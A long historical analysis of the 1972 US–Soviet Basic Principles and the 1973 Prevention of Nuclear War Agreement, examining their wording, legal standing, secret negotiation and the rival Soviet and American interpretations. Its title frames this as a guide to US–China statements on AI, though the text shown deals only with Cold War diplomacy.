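# The 1972 Basic Principles and the 1973 Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement, and what they imply for US–China statements on AI

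## What were the two accords, and what did they promise?

The Basic Principles of Relations and the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War are two short agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. President Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, General Secretary of the Soviet Communist Party, signed the first in Moscow on 29 May 1972 and the second in Washington on 22 June 1973. The two governments promised restraint towards each other in the first agreement, and in the second they promised to consult at once if a nuclear war seemed possible. Neither agreement had any means of enforcement. American and Chinese leaders have more recently made broadly similar joint statements about artificial intelligence, and the record of the Soviet–American agreements is some evidence of how far such statements can be relied on.

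By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union had been rivals for a quarter of a century. Each had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other, led a military alliance in Europe, and supported governments and movements elsewhere that were fighting the other's allies. They had come close to nuclear war in 1962, over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The easing of tension between them in the late 1960s and 1970s is usually called détente, and much of it happened at summits. Nixon visited the Soviet Union on 22–30 May 1972, and Brezhnev visited the United States on 18–25 June 1973.

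*U.S. Soviet Summits, 1972-1979* (1985), by the State Department's historians, lists a personal relationship between the leaders and the first limits on strategic nuclear arms as the two main achievements of the 1972 Moscow summit. It places the Basic Principles lower, but notes that Soviet leaders cared a great deal about them as an American admission that the Soviet Union was a full equal. It rates the agreement on preventing nuclear war as the most important of the ten from the 1973 visit.

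### Pledges beside an arms treaty

Both texts are declaratory accords, meaning agreements in which governments state how they intend to behave, without verification, penalties or detailed rules. Nixon and Brezhnev also signed two arms limits in Moscow on 26 May 1972, three days before the Basic Principles. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records these as an interim agreement on the overall level of offensive missile forces and a treaty on defences against missiles. Unlike the declaratory accords, the treaty set detailed rules and provided for verification. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) allowed each country to defend its capital and one field of missile silos, with at most a hundred launchers and a hundred interceptor missiles at the launch sites in each area. Each country would check on the other with its own instruments, in practice mostly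 satellites, and would neither interfere with the other's instruments nor hide things from them. A government that suspected cheating could count launchers and take the result to a standing commission. A party could leave on six months' notice if it explained which extraordinary events had forced it out.

### The Basic Principles

The document has twelve numbered principles. It fills less than three pages in *Letter Dated 2 June 1972 from the Permanent Representatives*, which the two countries' ambassadors to the United Nations, Malik and Bush (1972), sent to the Security Council. Five of the principles matter most for how the governments were to behave in a crisis.

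In the first of the 1972 Basic Principles, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that in the nuclear age there is no alternative to conducting their relations on the basis of "peaceful coexistence", and that differences of ideology need not prevent normal relations. Peaceful coexistence was a Soviet term for relations without war between states whose social systems continue to compete, and Washington and Moscow understood it differently. The commitment applied from the day of signature but required no particular act. The governments were to "proceed from" a shared determination, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that one of them had stopped doing so.

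The main commitments are in the second principle, in which the two governments promised to do their utmost to avoid military confrontations and prevent nuclear war, to always exercise restraint in their mutual relations, and to be ready to settle differences by peaceful means. These duties start at once and have no end date. Each government judges its own performance, because the document names nobody else to do it. Outsiders have no way to measure "utmost" or "restraint", so a government that sends a fleet towards a war zone can claim it showed restraint by not sending an army.

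The same principle also covers unilateral advantage, meaning gain at the other side's expense. Both governments "recognize" that efforts to obtain it, directly or indirectly, are inconsistent with the objectives they have just listed, but neither promises to stop seeking it. They also leave the term undefined. Seizing a strategic port would presumably count, but so might winning over a neutral government with loans and good diplomacy, which rival powers attempt all the time. The word "indirectly" extends the sentence to gains through allies and clients. Including these was sensible, because most of the rivalry took place there, but the drafters did not address how far a superpower is responsible for a client it only partly controls. In the next sentence, the governments likewise describe the renunciation of force as a prerequisite for peaceful relations, without directly promising it.

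Under the third principle, the two countries have a "special responsibility", shared with the other permanent members of the Security Council (Britain, France and China), to do everything in their power to prevent conflicts that would increase international tension. This is the widest duty in the document, because it covers the whole world and applies before any crisis begins. The practical commitment that follows is much weaker, since the governments will only "seek to promote conditions" in which all countries live in peace and free from outside interference. If one of them learned that a friendly state was about to attack a neighbour, the third principle would give it a general reason to act, but would not oblige it to warn the other superpower, hold back weapons or talk the friendly state out of attacking.

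The communiqué from the same summit suggests how much the two governments could disagree while still endorsing the principles. In it, the two delegations set out separate positions on Vietnam. The Soviet side declared solidarity with the peoples of Indochina and called for an end to the bombing of North Vietnam, while the American side wanted a ceasefire under international supervision and the return of its prisoners. The two governments thus pledged restraint during a war in which they backed opposite sides, and neither treated the new principles as settling anything about that war when stating its position.

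The eleventh principle fits a little awkwardly with the third, in which the two countries claim a special responsibility. Here they disclaim any special rights or advantages in world affairs, refuse to recognise anyone else's claim to them, and affirm the sovereign equality of all states. They add that their improving relations are not directed against third countries. The principle is best read as reassurance to smaller states and China, which had reason to fear that two superpowers on good terms would start settling world affairs between themselves. It is a weak constraint, because a government pressing its interests abroad will rarely describe them as special rights.

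Finally, the twelfth principle leaves untouched any obligations to other countries that either government had "earlier assumed". This broad exemption preserves the NATO treaty, the Warsaw Pact and every other existing commitment to a friendly state. If a promise to an ally conflicted with the pledge of restraint, the text would allow the government concerned to put the older promise first.

The remaining principles deal with keeping existing agreements, meeting regularly, limiting arms, trade, science and culture. In the tenth, the governments said they would establish joint commissions in every field where this was feasible. In the communiqué they created one for commerce, due to meet in Moscow that summer, and another for science and technology. They created none for the conduct described in the second and third principles, so they had no designated forum for discussing whether one of them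 had sought unilateral advantage. At the same summit they also concluded an agreement on incidents at sea, with specific procedures for ships and aircraft operating close together that made it clear whether a captain had complied.

### The Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement

The second text began as a Soviet proposal on the non-use of nuclear weapons and became something rather different over a year of negotiation. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, presented it to reporters on the day it was signed. Kissinger (1973), in *News Conference by Henry Kissinger*, recalled that officials had described the 1972 principles as a roadmap for a road that nobody was forced to travel. He said the new agreement would formalise some of those principles and extend them, particularly on consultation.

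The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1974) looks more like a treaty than the Basic Principles do, with a preamble, eight articles and two "Parties". In Article I, the parties agree that removing the danger of nuclear war, and of the use of nuclear weapons, is "an objective of their policies". A government can sincerely hold an objective for decades without reaching it. The parties also agree to act so as to prevent situations that could dangerously worsen their relations, avoid military confrontations, and exclude nuclear war between themselves or between either of them and other countries. Most of this repeats the second of the Basic Principles, sometimes word for word, but the extension to nuclear war with other countries is new. The duty applies continuously from signature, and each party again assesses its own compliance. A nuclear war would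 show that somebody had failed to comply, but short of that, what counts as "dangerous" is a matter of opinion.

Article II of the 1973 agreement is the nearest thing in either accord to a ban on force. Under it, each party will refrain from the threat or use of force against the other, the other's allies and other countries, but only "in circumstances which may endanger international peace and security". The parties also agreed only to "proceed from the premise" that each will refrain, and to let these considerations guide their foreign policies, which is a weaker commitment than agreeing to refrain.

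Reporters noticed the gap immediately. One pointed out that the Soviet Union had evidently not considered its 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia a danger to international peace, and that the United States had taken the same view of its own actions against North Vietnam. Did this not leave a large loophole? Kissinger replied that a government looking for an excuse to go to war will always find one. He also argued that the country using force does not settle by its own declaration whether peace is in danger, because other states' reactions are part of what creates the danger. That would provide a test of sorts, since other states' alarm is visible, but Kissinger offered this interpretation at a press conference and it does not appear in the article. He also said that moving large forces into sovereign countries would violate the spirit of the agreement, but he exempted the American bombing of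 Cambodia because it was already under way during the negotiations. That exemption has no basis in the wording either, so within hours of the signing, the chief American negotiator was deciding for himself where the condition applied.

Article III adds only that the parties will conduct their relations with each other and with other countries consistently with the agreement's purposes.

Article IV, the consultation clause, is different in kind, because it demands an identifiable act at an identifiable moment. There are three situations in which the duty begins:

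- relations between the United States and the Soviet Union appear to involve the risk of a nuclear conflict;
- relations between one of them and some other country appear to involve that risk, as Soviet relations with China might have done;
- relations between two outside countries appear to involve the risk of a nuclear war that would draw in one or both of the parties, as a regional war between their clients might.

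In any of these cases the two governments "shall immediately enter into urgent consultations" and make every effort to avert the risk. No other clause in the two accords uses "shall" to require a government to act.

This makes the clause partly checkable, because somebody with access to both governments' records could find out whether they talked, and how soon. But a risk must "appear" before the duty begins, and the parties did not say to whom. If Washington sees a nuclear risk and Moscow does not, or says it does not, Moscow can deny that the duty has begun. The parties also did not settle who should speak to whom, by what line, within how many hours, or what the armed forces should do in the meantime. A government could put its forces on alert before or while consulting and argue that it had complied. And a war between two clients, however bloody, does not trigger the duty until it starts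 to look nuclear, when the best time for talking has probably passed.

Kissinger described the consultation clause in two slightly different ways. Going through the articles, he said the two countries had to consult whenever there was a danger of nuclear confrontation, including one that arose from events elsewhere in the world. Later, when a reporter asked whether the United States had just become the referee between the Soviet Union and China, he said that a country contemplating nuclear war must first consult the other signatory, and that this duty was a mutual restraint and gave nobody a right to intervene around the world. The second version is narrower because it covers only a war that a government knows it is contemplating, and not a risk that arises without anyone intending it.

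Under Article V, either party may tell the Security Council, the Secretary-General, its allies or other governments how the consultations are going, but neither has to. Even an ally whose territory was at stake in the crisis would have no right under the agreement to be told that the talks were happening.

Under Article VI, the agreement does not affect the right of individual or collective self-defence, the provisions of the UN Charter, or obligations to allies or other countries in "treaties, agreements, and other appropriate documents". The exemption for obligations is broader than the one in the Basic Principles, which covered only obligations earlier assumed. The 1973 text drops the word "earlier", so it arguably covers commitments made after signature too, and it does not define which documents are appropriate. Article VI mattered most to the NATO countries, because their defence depended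 on an American threat to use nuclear weapons if a Soviet conventional attack was succeeding. Kissinger told reporters that the article covered the alliance fully, and that if war came anyway, the agreement placed no particular restraint on how to fight it. So the agreement contains no promise against using nuclear weapons first. But a government can also cite Article VI against almost any complaint under Article II by calling its use of force self-defence or help to an ally.

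Under Articles VII and VIII, the agreement has unlimited duration and entered into force on signature. It has no provisions for withdrawal, amendment or review, whereas the missile defence treaty had all three, including a review every five years. Permanence places little burden on the parties because the duties are so general that a government that has lost interest does not need to withdraw.

When a reporter asked which past crises the agreement would have prevented, Kissinger named Cuba and several of the Berlin crises but did not explain how. He conceded that restraint consists of things that do not happen, and that it is never easy to show why something has not happened. That is a fair point, but it also means that supporters of a declaratory accord can credit it with every quiet year and nobody can prove them wrong.

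### Legal standing

The two accords differ in formal legal status, though people often speak of them as a pair. *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Schachter, 1977) sets out the general rule that an international agreement is legally binding only if the parties intend it to be. Governments are often reluctant to state in writing that they do not intend to be bound, so lawyers infer the intention from other signs, such as how vague the language is, whether the text appears in official treaty collections, whether anyone registered it with the United Nations, and how governments described it to their parliaments. None of these signs is decisive, and neither is the agreement's title. A United Nations paper on Soviet treaty practice cites a Soviet textbook for the view that names such as "treaty" and "declaration" have, strictly speaking, no legal importance.

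Registration is the most concrete sign of how the two governments regarded the Basic Principles. Article 102 of the UN Charter obliges member states to register their treaties and international agreements, and a state cannot rely on an unregistered one before a UN body. The two ambassadors had the Basic Principles circulated as a Security Council document, which publicized the text but did not have the legal effect of registration. The American Society of International Law reprinted the *Basic Principles of Relations* (1972) among its official documents and cited the State Department's bulletin, not a treaty series, as the source. The *Basic Principles of Negotiations on the Further Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1974), which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on 21 June 1973, mentions three earlier accords between the two countries. The editors' footnotes give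 a treaty-series reference for two of them but none for the 1972 Basic Principles. This evidence suggests, but does not prove, that both governments treated the 1972 document as a political commitment.

That text of 21 June also shows that titles can mislead. It too is headed "Basic Principles", yet the United States registered it as an agreement. It repeats the language on unilateral advantage, which is missing from the articles of the Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement signed the next day, but only as a guide for negotiating arms limits.

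The United States registered the Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement on 12 February 1974, nearly eight months after signature. It also printed the text in its official treaty series, as the citation at the head of the *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1973) shows. These steps suggest that the agreement was binding, as do its articles, its reference to "Parties" and its clause on entry into force. Kissinger called it a formal obligation in his opening remarks, but when a reporter asked why the Senate would not vote on it as a treaty, he called it a general statement of policy that required no positive action from the United States, closer to a declaration of principles than to a set of specific obligations. The two descriptions are just about compatible, because an American president can bind the country internationally without a Senate vote, and a binding agreement can require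 very little.

The accords differ less in practice than in legal form. Schachter explains that when a government breaks a non-binding agreement, the other side cannot claim reparation or take the case to court. Breaking a binding agreement does give rise to such a claim in principle, but the parties to the 1973 agreement named no court, and a claimant would first have to show that circumstances endangered peace, or that a risk had appeared, while the other government denied it. Vague wording can still become definite through use. Schachter notes that parts of the UN Charter are just as abstract, and that they acquired a definite meaning because international bodies applied them over the years. Nobody was in a position to do that for either of the Soviet–American accords.

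On his account, even a non-binding pledge can work in two less formal ways. Inside a government, it serves as an instruction to officials. Between governments, it gives each side standing to complain about conduct that the other could previously have called its own business. The Basic Principles gave Washington and Moscow both of these benefits from May 1972, and the Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement added a duty to consult each other in June 1973.

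## How was the 1972 text agreed, and what did each side take it to mean?

The Basic Principles began as a Soviet draft, which Brezhnev handed to Kissinger in Moscow on 21 April 1972, a month before the summit. Kissinger was visiting in secret, mainly because of Vietnam. North Vietnam had invaded the South at the end of March, largely with Soviet weapons, and American bombers had since struck Hanoi. In mid-April, according to the State Department, Kissinger told the Soviets that his trip was in doubt unless they played a "helpful role" over the war.

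The American record of the meeting is the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 21 April, in volume XIV of *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976*. Brezhnev defended Soviet support for Hanoi at length and was about to leave for a ceremony in honour of Lenin's birthday when he produced the draft. He called it a considered proposal of the government and the party's Central Committee. He joked that if Kissinger weakened it, Moscow would announce that it had offered a very fine draft and Dr Kissinger was to blame, but if he strengthened it he could expect praise. Three days later, in *Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told his deputy, Alexander Haig, that he had brought back a statement of principles to sign at the summit. He wrote that it did not sound like much yet but predicted that it would look like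 a major event by the end of May.

### From the draft to the signed text

The Soviet draft's points on trade, science and culture, its disclaimer of special rights and its exemption of earlier obligations remained largely unchanged in the final text, some of them nearly word for word. The passages on how the two governments would behave changed significantly. American Foreign Relations' *The high point of superpower diplomacy* is therefore only partly right that the United States accepted the Soviet draft without significant changes.

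The Soviet draft contained neither "restraint" nor "unilateral advantage". Under its second point, the two countries would act so as "not to allow a military collision" and would show a will to negotiate. The signed version, reproduced in The World and Japan Database's *Basic Principles of Relations Between the United States of America* (1972), adds the promise of restraint and the sentence on unilateral advantage. The third principle, on the special responsibility of the great powers, is also new as a separate point, although the draft mentioned preventing situations that might aggravate the international situation. The negotiators kept the total at twelve by dropping a point about the treatment of diplomatic missions.

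They also changed the first principle. The Soviet draft called peaceful coexistence the "sole acceptable and essential basis" of relations. In the signed text there is "no alternative" to it "in the nuclear age", a reason an American president could accept without accepting anything else in Soviet doctrine. In the second principle, "equal security" became recognition of each country's security interests on the basis of equality. This change was probably substantive. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 22 April records Brezhnev telling Kissinger that American air bases would have to come up in later arms talks, and a signed principle of equal security would have given him a useful argument about them.

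The Soviet draft promised that better relations would not be directed against third countries and their "legitimate interests". The version the United Nations circulated omits "legitimate". This favoured weaker countries, because the word would have let the superpowers decide which of a smaller state's interests counted. The circulated version also adds a sentence recognising the sovereign equality of all states.

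Comparing the texts cannot show who proposed each change. Kissinger and his staff most likely supplied the words on restraint and unilateral advantage before they left Moscow on 24 April. The Soviet leadership had prepared its draft with some care and did not include those words, which suited American purposes well.

### How far the State Department was kept out

The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, sat beside Brezhnev on 21 April, but Kissinger brought two members of his White House staff and nobody from the State Department. When Brezhnev offered to abolish the Soviet foreign ministry if the Americans got rid of the State Department, Kissinger replied that Washington had made more progress on this than Moscow had. He also promised Brezhnev that only the president would see the record of their talks.

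This way of working was well established by then. Kissinger dealt privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, through what was known as the back channel. The National Security Archive (2007) recounts from Soviet documents that in February 1972, when Dobrynin was due to see Secretary of State William Rogers, Kissinger met Dobrynin first to go over what Rogers knew, and Dobrynin remarked that the situation was unique.

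Haig briefed Secretary of State Rogers about Kissinger's trip to Moscow on 19 April, the evening Kissinger left. But Haig (1972), in *Message From the President’s Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Haig)*, told Kissinger on 22 April that Rogers was calling "hourly" to find out what was going on. On 18 April, the day before Haig briefed Rogers, Kissinger had already promised China's ambassador to the United Nations a report on the Moscow talks, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1972) of 26 April.

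Part of the motive was to secure credit for Nixon. In the message announcing the statement of principles, Kissinger also explained how to present a breakthrough on missiles so that Nixon, rather than the chief arms negotiator, Gerard Smith, would get the credit. "No one knows about this", he wrote of the principles. The State Department's assistant secretary for European affairs, Martin Hillenbrand, helped with the wording of the communiqué at the summit, but by then Kissinger had had the principles for a month. As late as 1985, *Study on U.S.-Soviet Summits, 1972-1979* (High, 1985) noted that the Department's own historians had asked the White House for access to the records of certain summit conversations.

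Because of the secrecy, the American diplomats who covered Africa, Asia and the Middle East had no chance to ask what "unilateral advantage" would mean in the places they knew. This mattered because, as Schachter argues, a non-binding pledge works partly as an instruction to a government's own officials, and these diplomats would have been the people to notice a breach of the principles or advise against committing one. Including them would probably not have produced a clearer text, though. The Soviet foreign ministry took part throughout, and its own draft was no more precise.

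### What Moscow and Washington wanted

Moscow wanted the United States to acknowledge in writing that the Soviet Union was its equal, and Kissinger understood this. On the first day he conceded that Americans had once felt they had to deal with Moscow from superior strength, which Brezhnev called a complete waste of time. Kissinger then assured him that the Americans were now dealing with him as a complete equal.

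Brezhnev was also worried about being outranked by China. In a toast in Shanghai in February, Nixon had said that the American and Chinese peoples held the future of the world in their hands. Brezhnev brought this up on 21 and 22 April. Kissinger explained that the toast had come at the end of a very long banquet with a great deal of mao tai. On the second day he added that peace depended on Washington and Moscow, which could settle matters concretely, while the United States and other countries could settle them only theoretically. A joint declaration of principles, signed by the president in the Kremlin, would show publicly that the United States ranked the Soviet Union above China.

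Nixon and Kissinger hoped for a standard of conduct to which they could later hold Moscow, and the words on restraint and unilateral advantage gave them one. But their messages in April 1972 dealt much more with Vietnam than with the principles. On 23 April, Kissinger wrote to Haig that he had described future relations to Gromyko in glowing terms but made all of it conditional on an end to the war. "So far they have made all the concessions", he wrote of the Soviets. Haig warned him in a reply on 24 April that Nixon had a nagging concern that Kissinger had really gone to Moscow to prepare the summit. The same day, Kissinger claimed in a message to Nixon that they had used the summit "ruthlessly as a means of pressure". The principles take up one short paragraph out of eight in that message, and one out of eight in his message to Haig.

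The pressure achieved little. Kissinger credited Moscow with getting Hanoi to agree to a private meeting on 2 May, and he noted that one of Brezhnev's trusted associates had travelled to Hanoi. But Brezhnev had told him that he could not negotiate for the North Vietnamese, and the meeting made no progress. On 8 May Nixon announced that the United States was mining North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships unloaded. Many in Washington expected Moscow to call off the summit. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1972) records that on 16 May Kissinger told the Chinese ambassador that the summit now appeared to be going forward.

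The Soviet leaders wanted the summit and its documents enough to receive Nixon while he was mining an ally's ports, and Nixon signed without the help over Vietnam that he had demanded. Before the principles existed, each government had shown that it would tolerate a good deal of unrestrained behaviour by the other for the sake of the relationship. This makes it harder to believe that either expected the principles to govern a client's war.

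Kissinger later ranked the document fairly low. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, he names the limits on missiles and missile defences as the summit's most important agreements, then mentions that the two sides "also published" a statement of principles.

### The two readings of peaceful coexistence

The clearest Soviet account of what the principles meant is a February 1973 article by Georgy Arbatov in *Kommunist*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal. Arbatov directed the Soviet Academy of Sciences' institute for the study of the United States. His article was an authoritative statement of the official line, but he was also trying to persuade party readers who might have thought détente a surrender, so he had strong reason to stress how little Moscow had conceded.

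Arbatov (1973), in *Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations*, argues that socialist and capitalist states must not fight each other, because a nuclear war would be suicidal. But he thinks governments could not end the struggle between socialism and capitalism by agreement even if they wished to, because it arises from class interests and objective laws of social development. They can, however, conduct it by safer means. He quotes Brezhnev's promise to steer the contest away from war, "dangerous conflicts" and unlimited competition in weapons.

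This distinction permits revolutions and wars of "national liberation", the Soviet term for struggles against colonial or Western-backed rule. Arbatov attributes the upheavals in Asia, Africa and Latin America to deep social change and ridicules Americans who blamed them on a communist conspiracy. If he is right, a revolution in which Washington loses an ally does not count as a "unilateral advantage", because Moscow did not cause it. Helping the revolutionaries is then a duty of solidarity. Brezhnev had used almost the same language with Kissinger on 21 April, when he said that the Soviet Union was fulfilling its "international duty" to a socialist country in Vietnam and made no secret of supporting peoples who fought for independence.

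The Americans hoped for nearly the reverse. They worried much less about a deliberate Soviet attack on the United States, which American nuclear weapons already deterred, than about a series of Soviet gains in poorer countries. They therefore valued Soviet restraint mainly if it applied in those countries.

If Moscow sent rifles and advisers to a left-wing movement fighting a pro-Western government in Africa, American and Soviet officials could both quote the principles accurately and still disagree about whether the aid violated them. The American would call it an effort to gain an advantage "indirectly", a word used in the second principle. The Soviet would reply that the two superpowers' relations remained peaceful, that the movement had its own reasons to fight, and that the principles contained nothing about abandoning it.

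They also disagreed about what "unilateral advantage" referred to. Arbatov welcomed the phrase and overstated it by calling it a renunciation, though the second principle does not go that far. He applied it to the United States, as a repudiation of the American doctrine that Washington needed military superiority over the Soviet Union. He did not include the pledge of restraint among the provisions he singled out, although he presented them only as examples. He also called peaceful coexistence the main "contractual principle" of relations between the two countries, which implies a higher legal status than the unregistered text seems to have had.

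Arbatov's explanation of why the Americans signed must have been especially unwelcome in Washington. He thought that the balance of forces was shifting towards socialism and that defeat in Vietnam had forced the American ruling class to adapt. He granted that Nixon had wanted a foreign success before the 1972 election, but asked why a president should now seek votes through détente when politicians fifteen years earlier had sought them through anti-communism. On this account, the Basic Principles recorded a Soviet gain, and there was no reason for the trend behind it to stop.

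The two readings overlapped. Neither allowed a direct war, and Brezhnev's exclusion of "dangerous conflicts" meant Washington could object to a Soviet arms shipment on the ground that the region was explosive. That would at least have been an argument about facts. But the text didn't define how dangerous a conflict had to be, so each government could judge its own interventions safe.

### Was the ambiguity a mistake?

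*The high point of superpower diplomacy* says that the declaration "papered over" the conflicting interests at the heart of the rivalry, put appearance in place of substance and was bound to disappoint. This is a fair, if somewhat harsh, description of the text, but the wording was not the result of carelessness. Kissinger knew what the Soviet position was, because Brezhnev had explained it to him shortly before handing over the draft in the same meeting. Americans had also been suspicious of the phrase "peaceful coexistence" for years. Arbatov recalled that they used to call it an "insidious invention" to lull the West.

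The defence of the ambiguity is that neither side would have signed a clearer text. The summit talks on Vietnam support this. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* on Vietnam, Gromyko said that Brezhnev would like something joint in the communiqué, but admitted that he did not yet know what it could say. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* on the communiqué, Kissinger offered to shorten the American statement because he did not want "two pages of disagreement" in the document. The two sides ended up with separate statements. If they could not write a common paragraph about one war that both wanted settled, they were not going to agree on a rule for all the others. Brezhnev also had reason not to renounce revolutionary movements, since the Chinese were already calling the Soviet leaders "social imperialists" and would have used it against them.

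This defence shows that Nixon and Brezhnev could not have agreed on a shared definition, but not that they had to hide the lack of one. Three months earlier, the United States and China had openly stated their disagreements in the Shanghai Communiqué.

The Shanghai Communiqué, which the United States and China issued at the end of Nixon's visit in February 1972, is unusual in setting out each government's own views before listing what they agree on. Kissinger had brought a conventional draft that stressed common ground to Beijing the previous October, but Premier Zhou Enlai rejected it and proposed this format instead. The Chinese side states that nations want liberation and people want revolution, and that China firmly supports the struggles of oppressed peoples. The American side states its support for individual freedom and for its allies in South Korea and Japan. The points of agreement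 include a commitment not to seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region and the principle of peaceful coexistence, so the United States had already accepted that phrase from one communist power before Brezhnev asked for it.

This form prevented either government from being surprised later. When China helped a revolutionary movement, an American official could dislike it but could not say that Beijing had promised otherwise, because China had stated its support in print above the agreed points. The equivalent Soviet statement was in a top-secret memorandum, so an American who read only the Basic Principles could reasonably conclude that Moscow had given something up.

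The Shanghai Communiqué also contained some ambiguity. In it, the United States "acknowledges" that Chinese on both sides of the strait regard Taiwan as part of China and does not challenge that position, but stops short of endorsing it. That ambiguity is limited to one dispute that both governments could name, whereas the Basic Principles are vague about "restraint", "unilateral advantage" and "peaceful coexistence", the terms that determine what the whole document means.

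In his message to Nixon of 24 April, Kissinger called the Moscow version "far stronger and more substantive" than the Beijing one, and was glad to have avoided the "nightmarish confrontations" of the earlier negotiation. He referred to it as the final communiqué, but he almost certainly meant the principles, since the two delegations were still haggling over the communiqué in the last days of May. His judgement looks wrong in retrospect, because the Moscow text sounded stronger as a result of leaving the disagreements out.

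Brezhnev might still have signed the principles if each side had added a separate paragraph on what they meant. He was willing to state the Soviet view directly to Kissinger, his government published it in *Kommunist* nine months later, and he accepted separate statements on Vietnam in the communiqué. The main reason to doubt this is that he wanted the principles as proof that the United States now shared a view of the world with the Soviet Union as an equal. An American paragraph explaining that Washington did not accept the Soviet meaning of peaceful coexistence would have undermined that proof. Nixon, with an election in November, also had little reason to insist on one.

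## How did a Soviet proposal on nuclear non-use become a promise to consult?

Besides the Basic Principles, Brezhnev wanted a much bolder treaty on nuclear weapons. On 12 May 1972, ten days before Nixon arrived in Moscow, Dobrynin gave Kissinger a draft in which the two countries would "undertake the obligation not to use nuclear weapons against each other". The quoted wording comes from a 2006 newspaper report on newly released British papers, which webofevil's blog post *Soviets befuddled by British civil service* reproduces. Thirteen months later, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement. It made removing the danger of nuclear war an objective of policy, and the only firm duty it imposed was to consult.

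### Why Washington could not accept a ban

A ban would have undercut the American threat to use nuclear weapons first, on which NATO's defence depended. Kissinger described some of the weaknesses of NATO's armies to British officials on 19 April 1973. According to the Office of the Historian's record, he said British forces had supplies for 14 days of fighting, the Belgians 8, the Germans 36 and the Americans about 90, and he complained that each country calculated its figure differently. He also had no confidence that the allies could order the use of battlefield nuclear weapons sensibly. The threat therefore depended heavily on Soviet leaders being unsure what an American president would do. A signed promise not to use nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union would have removed much of that uncertainty.

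China was the other difficulty. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their common border in 1969, and Soviet leaders worried about China's growing nuclear force. The United States had no treaty with China, but Nixon had just visited Beijing, and Moscow could not rule out some American response to a Soviet attack on China. A ban would have given Soviet leaders much less to fear from that response, and the Chinese would probably have concluded that Nixon had given Moscow permission to attack.

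They had some grounds for suspicion, because Moscow had tried something similar before. Kleiman (1973), in *The Real Question…Europe's Security*, retells an episode from the early arms talks that the journalist John Newhouse had just made public in a book. In July 1970 Soviet negotiators formally proposed that the two superpowers act together to prevent a "provocative" attack by any other nuclear power, or retaliate together if they were too late to prevent it. The negotiators plainly had China in mind, although Britain and France also had nuclear weapons. Washington immediately refused and told its NATO allies, so that they would not hear of the proposal from someone else. In 1972 Nixon and Kissinger did not refuse the Soviet proposal, and they did not tell most of the allies about it.

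### The British are asked to help

On 21 July 1972 the American side put hypothetical cases to Dobrynin to find out what the ban would cover. While Kissinger waited for answers, he looked for help with a reply. He kept the State Department out of this, as he had with the Basic Principles. His own staff had written two possible replies, but he liked neither. So he turned to the British, in particular Sir Thomas Brimelow, a deputy under-secretary at the Foreign Office.

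The British papers published by the National Security Archive include Brimelow's account of his meeting with Kissinger in Washington on 10 August. Kissinger talked to him for about two hours in the morning. Brimelow and his colleagues then wrote a third reply with Helmut Sonnenfeldt, who handled Soviet and European affairs on Kissinger's staff. Kissinger amended it and accepted it as a working paper that afternoon. At this stage Nixon had not seen any of the American drafts. No American official outside the White House knew about the Soviet proposal, and Kissinger had consulted no other NATO government.

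The British mostly tried to make the White House's reply to Moscow as harmless as possible. Brimelow thought that any text Moscow might accept was likely to weaken confidence in the American deterrent, and that it would be better not to follow up the proposal at all. But he doubted that anybody could dissuade the White House. He therefore wanted the text to make clear that the United States remained loyal to the UN Charter and its treaty commitments, so that the European allies would have less reason to doubt it.

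Kissinger expected the Soviets to retreat. He told Brimelow that they usually opened with an extreme position, fell back to their real instructions if the other side stayed cool, and could then be drawn into talks that made the proposal safe. He compared this process to peeling an onion. When he saw the joint draft, he immediately recognised that it offered Moscow only some deference to the status of the two superpowers. He thought Moscow might drop the idea or come back with another version.

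The next day Sir Burke Trend, the cabinet secretary, reported to Prime Minister Edward Heath, mentioning that the British code name for the business was "Hullabaloo" and that Kissinger did not know it. Kissinger had learned it by the following April, when he asked his British visitors whether they should discuss what they called "hulla ballu", as the American note-taker spelled it. Kissinger had allowed Brimelow to take the two Soviet drafts home provided they stayed in Trend's office and nobody copied them. Trend promptly sent papers to the foreign and defence secretaries, noting that this was a formal breach of Kissinger's terms.

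The British had a further reason to oblige. They were also asking Washington for help in keeping their submarine missiles effective against Soviet defences (Burr 2021, *Concern About Future U.S. Reliability Influenced British Quest for Trident Missiles*). On the day of the Hullabaloo talks, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission offered a British defence official, Patrick Nairne, four options for doing so. Kissinger had little need to make one favour a condition of the other, and neither Brimelow nor Nairne recorded him doing so.

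### What the Soviets thought the ban would cover

The Soviet leaders answered the American questions in writing in September. Kissinger and Dobrynin exchanged messages on the subject at the White House on 7 September, according to the Office of the Historian's *Post-Moscow Summit Discussions and Issues, June–August 1972*. The Soviet message, in the Office's *Message From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon*, deals with three cases.

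In the first, one superpower attacks the other's European allies with conventional weapons only. The Soviet leaders agreed that the defending superpower could reply with nuclear weapons, because their draft exempted alliance obligations. But they wanted both governments to "localize" any such use and to do nothing that would make the United States or the Soviet Union a target. The two alliances might then fight a nuclear war in Germany and Poland while leaving American and Soviet territory alone. A West German would have found this little better than an outright ban, because the deterrent was supposed to protect his country by putting Soviet cities at risk.

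The other two cases concerned countries outside the alliances. The Americans had asked whether either power might use nuclear weapons to help a state with which it had no treaty, as in the Middle East, or to stop a serious upset to the global balance, such as Soviet or American troops entering India. The Soviet leaders rejected both exceptions. If the treaty allowed them, they asked, "in what situations would it be valid at all?"

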